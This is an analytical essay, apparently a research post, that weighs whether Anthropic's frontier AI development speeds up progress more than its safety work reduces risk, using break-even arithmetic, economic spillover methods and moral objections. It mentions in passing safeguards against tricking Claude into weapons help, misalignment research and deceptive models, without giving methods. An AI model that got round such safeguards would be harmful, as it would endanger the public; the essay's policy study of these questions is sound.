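Anthropic's six-week delay offers only one natural experiment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. With a standard deviation of two months in release timing, a single release would have to move by almost four months before anyone could rule out chance. If OpenAI responded by taking six weeks longer over its own next model, that would be a remarkable success for Anthropic's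 strategy, but it would look like an ordinary slipped deadline.

Researchers have far more data on small developers. *Racing to Release* (2026) studies models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, that were adapted from other people's published models. Each one's starting point is public, and there are enough to compare models that began in the same month. Among these, later releases tended to get less recognition, which suggests that developers there have a reason to hurry. But adapting a finished model is cheap, so this is only weak evidence about companies that spend billions on a training run.

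### Models that outsiders can't see

All of these calculations use public releases, which are becoming a worse guide to progress. In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that Anthropic had an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos and didn't plan to release it. Mills' *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) reported that by November, employees at both companies feared that some unreleased models were too powerful ever to release.

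Secrecy can hide progress or cause outsiders to misjudge its timing and cause. If OpenAI speeds up its research in response to Claude but keeps the resulting model internal for eight months, an outsider will see the improvement eight months late and probably attribute it to a more recent event. If OpenAI never releases the model, the response won't appear in the data.

AI companies have limited information about each other's progress. Anthropic promises to delay development if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but it warns that in many cases it won't have enough information to know whether such a promise applies. A company that lacks this information also can't know how much less advanced its rivals would be without its influence.

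Anthropic's policy lets outsiders date some of its internal models. If the company decides that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from serious misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. This rule should cover the models that matter most for acceleration. However, dates from Anthropic alone would not show when its rivals responded.

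### How economists separate learning from lost sales

Outside AI, economists have faced a similar difficulty in measuring how one company's research affects others. When a company spends more on research, other companies can benefit by learning from it, but they can also lose customers to its better products. A simple comparison of one company's research with its competitors' profits can't separate these two effects.

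In 2013 Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen published the best-known solution, based on several hundred American companies between 1981 and 2001. They calculated two totals for each company:

K = Σ tⱼ × Rⱼ  and  C = Σ mⱼ × Rⱼ

Rⱼ is the accumulated research of another company j. The weight tⱼ is high if the two companies' patents are in similar technical fields, and mⱼ is high if they sell similar products. K therefore represents research that a company could learn from, and C represents research that threatens its sales.

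The method works because some pairs of companies have similar technology but sell different products, or the reverse. IBM and Intel, for example, worked on similar technology but mostly sold different things. If Intel's research helped IBM, it was more likely because IBM learned from it than because of anything to do with customers.

| What the economists looked at | Expected effect of more K | Expected effect of more C |
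|---|---|---|
| Patents and productivity | Rise | Little change |
| Market value | Rise | Fall |

Shared causes were a problem here too, because a promising new field makes every company in it do more research and become more productive. The economists therefore used changes in federal and state tax credits, which made research cheaper for some companies than for others for reasons unrelated to the technology. They found that the benefit companies got from learning from each other's research far outweighed the harm from losing sales to competitors. Extra research returned about 55% to society, compared with about 21% to the company that paid for it.

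Economists usually treat this gap as an argument for subsidising research. For someone who thinks AI is moving too fast, it measures a harm that the company doesn't bear. It is also a reason to doubt any estimate that counts only what Anthropic does with its own chips. However, the size of the spillover from a secretive AI company today can't be inferred from an average for American industry before 2001.

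Applying the method to AI would require data that isn't yet public. OpenAI and Google are close to Anthropic in both technology and customers, so K and C would rise together. To separate their effects, a study would need to include companies that resemble Anthropic in only one of these ways. For example, a company that trains language models for biology could learn from Anthropic without losing customers to it, while a seller of older programming tools might lose customers but learn nothing. AI developers also reveal little through patents, so researchers would have to measure technical closeness another way, perhaps from job histories or the topics each company's teams work on.

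Measuring spillover between developers would also require an event that changes one developer's research for reasons unrelated to its rivals. A delay in connecting data centres to the electricity grid might be one. If a late connection left Anthropic with a fifth less computing power for six months, and OpenAI's progress slowed a few months later, the slowdown would be fairly good evidence of spillover, as long as the shortage of grid connections hadn't also delayed OpenAI.

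Finally, someone would have to measure the capabilities of each company's internal models every month, using the same tests. Anthropic's outside evaluators have begun work, and Amodei notes that the White House accord recommends similar steps across the industry. If evaluators at several companies kept comparable records, they could date a breakthrough at one company and look for faster progress at the others. They would not need to wait for releases or publish anything that would help a competitor.

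## How much acceleration the safety benefits could justify

Whether Anthropic can justify accelerating AI progress by, say, two months depends on how much its safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe and how much risk each lost month adds. Even an exact figure for the company's effect on timelines is therefore not enough to decide whether it should build frontier models.

### The break-even calculation

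The simplest way to combine these is:

M = b / c

- M is the break-even acceleration in months.
- b is the fall in the probability of catastrophe that the developer's safety work brings, in percentage points.
- c is the rise in that probability from losing one month.

A developer reduces the overall risk if it brings transformative AI forward by less than M months, and increases it if the acceleration is greater.

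Gan's model of an AI race gives a rough estimate of c. Its "value of a month" is the cumulative hazard that one more month of delay removes. This is 8.3% if the risk at full speed is 75%, and 1.7% if that risk is 25%. A small change in cumulative hazard changes the probability of catastrophe by that amount times the chance of survival.

| | Full-speed risk of 75% | Full-speed risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|
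| Value of a month (cumulative hazard) | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Chance of survival | 25% | 75% |
| Extra risk from losing one month | 2.1 points | 1.3 points |
| Acceleration that a 3-point benefit offsets | 1.4 months | 2.3 months |

The 3 points are an illustration, because nobody has measured how much Anthropic's safety work reduces the risk.

If safety work removes a fixed proportion of the hazard instead of a fixed number of points, the amount of acceleration it justifies hardly depends on how dangerous AI is. The total hazard is 1.39 in the first case and 0.29 in the second. Dividing each total by the value of a month in that case gives about 17 months, so work that removes a tenth of the hazard offsets about 1.7 months of acceleration. People who disagree sharply about the risk from AI could therefore agree on how much acceleration a safety technique would justify.

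These figures cover only the final takeoff period and assume that every developer slows down. In Gan's model, each of three developers causes a third of the hazard, so if only one arrives a month earlier, the extra risk is about 0.7 points in the first case and 0.4 in the second. Most of Anthropic's possible effects on investment and rivals would also affect the other developers' pace, so the figures for all developers are more appropriate for those effects.

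The value of a month also depends on how quickly safety research progresses. The 8.3% is roughly the difference between two effects of a month's delay: added safety knowledge lowers the risk by 10.8%, and longer exposure to dangerous systems raises it by 2.6%. If the full-speed period lasts 9 months instead of 18, exposure raises the risk by 6.4%, and losing a month raises it by only about 1.2 points. If safety research achieved nothing, delay would increase the risk. The method is also of little use to people who think the risk is low, because the calibration fails when the full-speed risk is below about 12%. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have medians of 5% to 10%.

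A more serious omission is the danger from the developer's own systems. When one of the three developers in the model races instead of nearly stopping, its rivals arrive only about two months earlier, but the risk of catastrophe rises from 57% to 75%. Its safety work would have to lower the risk by 18 percentage points to make up for this, compared with about 4 for the two months alone. Anthropic's defenders can reply that its systems are safer than average, and that rivals would take over its chips and customers if it stopped. Both would shrink the reduction needed, but a company could still pass the break-even test on speed while making the world more dangerous.

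### Early months and late months

A month lost to acceleration in 2022 may have done much less harm than a month lost near the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that safety research will speed up once AGI exists, because researchers can then test the real system and use it to help with the research, instead of studying weaker systems and guessing which methods will still work. He expects very rapid safety progress for some weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about another year, and then a slowdown as the tractable problems run out.

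On these assumptions, a small change to the length of a pause after AGI arrives matters more than an equally small change to AGI's arrival date. In several of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to develop AGI quickly and then pause before deploying it. If he is right, we should worry more that competition from Anthropic will shorten this pause by a month than that Anthropic will bring AGI forward by a month.

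He considers only the interests of people alive today. About 170,000 of them die every day, and he hopes superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths, so delay would mean deaths that the break-even calculation leaves out. But this loss is small compared with the value of a late month. In his model, about 0.2% of people die each month before AGI. Ignoring discounting, a month's delay therefore benefits people alive today if it raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by more than about 0.2% of its current value. On Gan's figures, a month of delay raises it by 8.3% or 1.7% of its current value. An early month might not raise it by as much as 0.2%.

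In Gan's model, safety knowledge grows at a constant rate and three quarters of the hazard falls in the last 3 months of an 18-month period, so losing a month of safety work at the start does at least as much harm as losing one near the end. The case for valuing late months more depends on safety research getting faster, and Bostrom assumes the rates rather than measuring them. Better AI also can't speed up some kinds of preparation. For example, a legislature may need two years to pass a law whether or not researchers have an AGI to study.

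Suppose that an early month is worth a tenth as much as a late one, or about 0.2 points. A 3-point benefit would then offset more than a year of early acceleration. This would suggest that careful companies did little harm by entering the race early, unless doing so added many more months of acceleration. Karnofsky was considering the number of months rather than the value of each. He expected a careful company to add far fewer once the race had started, so he thought worse of the idea in mid-2022 than in 2023. He thought the harm continued to shrink during 2023.

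The total harm is the number of months by which AI is brought forward multiplied by the risk each month adds. A company that brought AI forward by 12 early months, at 0.2 points each, would add 2.4 points of risk, while a single late month could add 2.1.

Karnofsky's more favourable view in 2023 was also conditional. He thought a careful company could make large profits while keeping its effect on timelines small, if it released nothing more advanced than other companies already had. Anthropic now releases the most capable public models, so it no longer meets this condition. Carlsmith says there is at least some evidence that early investors got the impression Anthropic had committed to not pushing the frontier. He also thinks it made sacrifices to avoid doing so, which suggests that its reluctance was genuine while it lasted.

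### Which benefits need a frontier developer

The calculation should count only the benefits the developer couldn't achieve while behind the leaders. If a company six months behind could deliver 2 of the 3 points, only 1 point would be left to justify catching up. That point would justify two or three weeks of acceleration.

In his interview with Wiblin, Karnofsky described three ways a competitive frontier company can reduce risks: developing cheap safety measures that others adopt, making responsibility an advantage in recruiting, and telling the world what its models can do. Carlsmith adds several more, including advocating for regulation or a pause and switching to large-scale automated safety research at the right time.

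| Claimed benefit | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Cheap safety measures that rivals copy | A competitive product to try them on, though not necessarily the best one |
| Pressure on rivals through recruiting | A company that researchers want to join, which is easier for a leader |
| Research on dangerous behaviour in the strongest models | Access to those models, which a company or a law could give to outsiders |
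| Public evidence about capabilities and risks | The same access, and permission to publish |
| Advocacy for regulation or a pause | No models at all, although a leading developer may be more credible |
| A pause to do safety research before rivals catch up | A real lead |

Karnofsky's favourite comparison for the first benefit is a campaign, funded by Open Philanthropy, that asked food companies to promise to buy only cage-free eggs. Many companies agreed because it was cheap and they disliked the bad publicity. The comparison supports looking for cheap safety measures and pressing companies to adopt them, but a group doesn't have to be an AI developer to do this, just as the campaigners didn't have to produce eggs.

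Outsiders would find it harder to show that a safety measure works in a real business. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which make it much harder to trick Claude into helping with weapons, had to be cheap to run and avoid blocking too many innocent requests, because customers complained when that happened. Anthropic could learn from those complaints and a university group couldn't, but a company a few months behind the frontier would also have had customers to learn from.

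Studying the strongest models gives a frontier company better evidence, though not always enough. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protections because it could no longer argue convincingly that one of its models posed little risk of helping people make chemical or biological weapons. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high more than nine months later, even after a large trial. A company in this position can't easily persuade a government to act, however good its models are.

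Only the last benefit in the table clearly requires being ahead. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes a plan in which the leading company uses a lead of 2 to 9 months to work on misalignment. One month is between a ninth and a half of that lead. In the paper's most ambitious plan, countries cooperate to provide ten years for this work, of which one month is less than 1%.

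The leader stays just as far ahead if the whole field speeds up by a month, but loses a month of its lead if it gives rivals a month's worth of techniques. Spillover to rivals can therefore reduce the benefit that is supposed to justify Anthropic's acceleration, and Anthropic's lead is currently small.

Even a longer lead might not be enough. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines when a developer can pause to keep the danger below a fixed ceiling and still finish before its lead runs out. The pause has to start before the danger passes the ceiling and last long enough to make the later stages safe. In one scenario, the developer would need 35.5 months of safety learning even if it paused immediately, but its lead allows only 12.

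A lead also reduces the risk only if the company uses it for safety. If a pause would reduce the risk by 6 points but there is only a 50% chance that Anthropic would pause, the expected benefit is 3 points. Carlsmith is wary of any argument that relies on Anthropic taking such steps at a large cost to its business.

Anthropic's record gives some reason for this caution. In February 2026 it replaced its promise to keep the risks of its own models acceptable whatever competitors did. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes this as abandoning commitments, including one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic justified the change partly by saying the old rules discouraged it from admitting that a model had become dangerous, because the admission would trigger expensive protections or a pause.

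Under its current policy, Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer thinks the lead is significant. If every competitor with a model that can automate AI research can make a strong case for safety, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good. Neither promise covers a close race in which some competitors are careless, the situation Anthropic's defenders usually describe.

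### Choosing for everyone who thinks alike

Some people object to the whole calculation because it treats everybody else's choices as fixed. If several companies reason the same way, each may find that its own effect is small, even though together they speed up AI a lot. On this view, people should act as they would want all like-minded people to act.

Suppose that two careful companies each bring a milestone forward by one month if the other exists, but by four months together. Each one's safety work reduces the risk by 3 points. If a lost month costs 2.1 points, each company passes its own test. Together, they remove 6 points of risk and add 8.4, so the pair fails. (If a lost month costs 1.3 points, the pair adds only 5.2 and passes.)

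Karnofsky accepts this kind of reasoning for littering, where the world would be better if everyone who thinks alike behaved well. He told Wiblin that AI is different, because he sees little or no correlation between his decision to leave the race and those of the many players who don't share his worries. He said "you didn't just defect in a prisoner's dilemma" if you try to kill tigers that are trying to kill you in the wilderness.

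Carlsmith gives the same answer about developers who intend to race regardless of what others do. He also considers the idea that Anthropic should follow the policy those developers would choose if they had better values and beliefs, but finds it less natural.

This is a good answer to anyone who wants Anthropic to behave as though every developer would follow it. It is less convincing for the two companies in the example, because they think alike. Plenty of people at Anthropic share Karnofsky's worries, and so do some at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. When he imagines all of them staying away from AI companies, his argument depends on his guess that AI would slow down only slightly, not on their decisions being uncorrelated.

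Like-minded people have also made the same choice at different times. OpenAI's founders wanted a careful organisation at the frontier, Anthropic's founders later wanted a more careful one, and the two companies now push each other to move faster. Anyone who recommends this reasoning should expect more people to use it, and should include some of the acceleration those people cause in the estimate.

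Competitors could also slow down because they see Anthropic doing so, whether or not they think like Anthropic. Some economic models of AI races predict this when companies can observe each other quickly. Karnofsky's description of the other players also looks somewhat too bleak, given that other companies supported Amodei's call to slow down, though they supported a joint slowdown.

### Whether rivals' behaviour can excuse the risk

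Another objection is that building systems that might kill everyone is wrong even if a rival would otherwise build worse ones. The break-even calculation offsets the danger a company creates with the danger it prevents, and many moral views don't allow this. Under such views, it is wrong for a chemical plant to poison a river even if its profits pay for better filters at a dirtier plant upstream.

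Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, but surgeons normally get the patient's consent, and AI companies haven't asked most of the people they are putting at risk. Karnofsky's comparison with tigers has a similar weakness, since fighting off a tiger doesn't usually endanger bystanders.

Carlsmith agrees with much of this. He thinks the technology has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic itself could cause the disaster. He writes that "no private company should be in a position to impose this kind of risk", and that a wiser and better coordinated world would not let any company develop superintelligence with current knowledge. He concludes that the world should restrain all the companies, but not that Anthropic should shut down alone while the others continue.

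Carlsmith answers the moral objection mostly with an intuition and doesn't try to settle the ethics in detail. He knows safety researchers at AI companies, and it seems to him both useful and permissible for at least some of them to work there. This is fairly weak support for the company as a whole, because a person who studies deceptive behaviour in models imposes much less risk than the people who decide to train a stronger one. Carlsmith himself judges the work separately from the company, and says he might work at a company even if he thought it did more harm than good overall.

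One commenter complained that Carlsmith had overlooked working for an international treaty to restrain every developer, but he does discuss working for restraint from outside the companies. He thinks some people should do this while others work on making AI safe, because no one can rely on a very long pause. He also thinks AI companies are well placed to help make restraint more likely, for example by sharing credible evidence of danger. Someone who believes that imposing the risk is simply wrong would not accept this, because a company's providing good evidence of a danger doesn't make it permissible for the company to create that danger.

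### When to leave the race

Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic "should basically just unilaterally drop out of the race". His essay doesn't specify what conditions would make that a good idea, and another commenter asked what they would be.

The break-even calculation suggests some ways Anthropic's acceleration could stop being justified even if its intentions didn't change. The benefit would shrink if competitors had already copied its cheap safety measures and its remaining plans required a lead it didn't have. Each lost month would do more harm if the final period had begun and safety research was finally moving quickly. Anthropic could also speed up AI more as it became larger and more successful. If its safety work is worth 3 points and each lost month does 2.1 points of harm, the work justifies speeding up AI by one month but not by two.

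This moment would be hard to recognise. The benefit and the acceleration are both uncertain by more than the difference between passing and failing, and Anthropic's managers have strong financial reasons to believe the favourable figures. Waiting for clear proof of danger could also delay a pause until it is too late to work.

Carlsmith wishes he were more confident that Anthropic would leave at the right time, given its commercial and institutional momentum. Anthropic says in its policy that it would "strongly consider pausing" even in situations its promises don't cover. But since Carlsmith wrote his essay in November 2025, the company has sold shares to the public and signed huge computing contracts it can't cancel. If it stopped building frontier models, it would still have to pay for the computing capacity, and its rivals would probably be the customers most willing to take it over.
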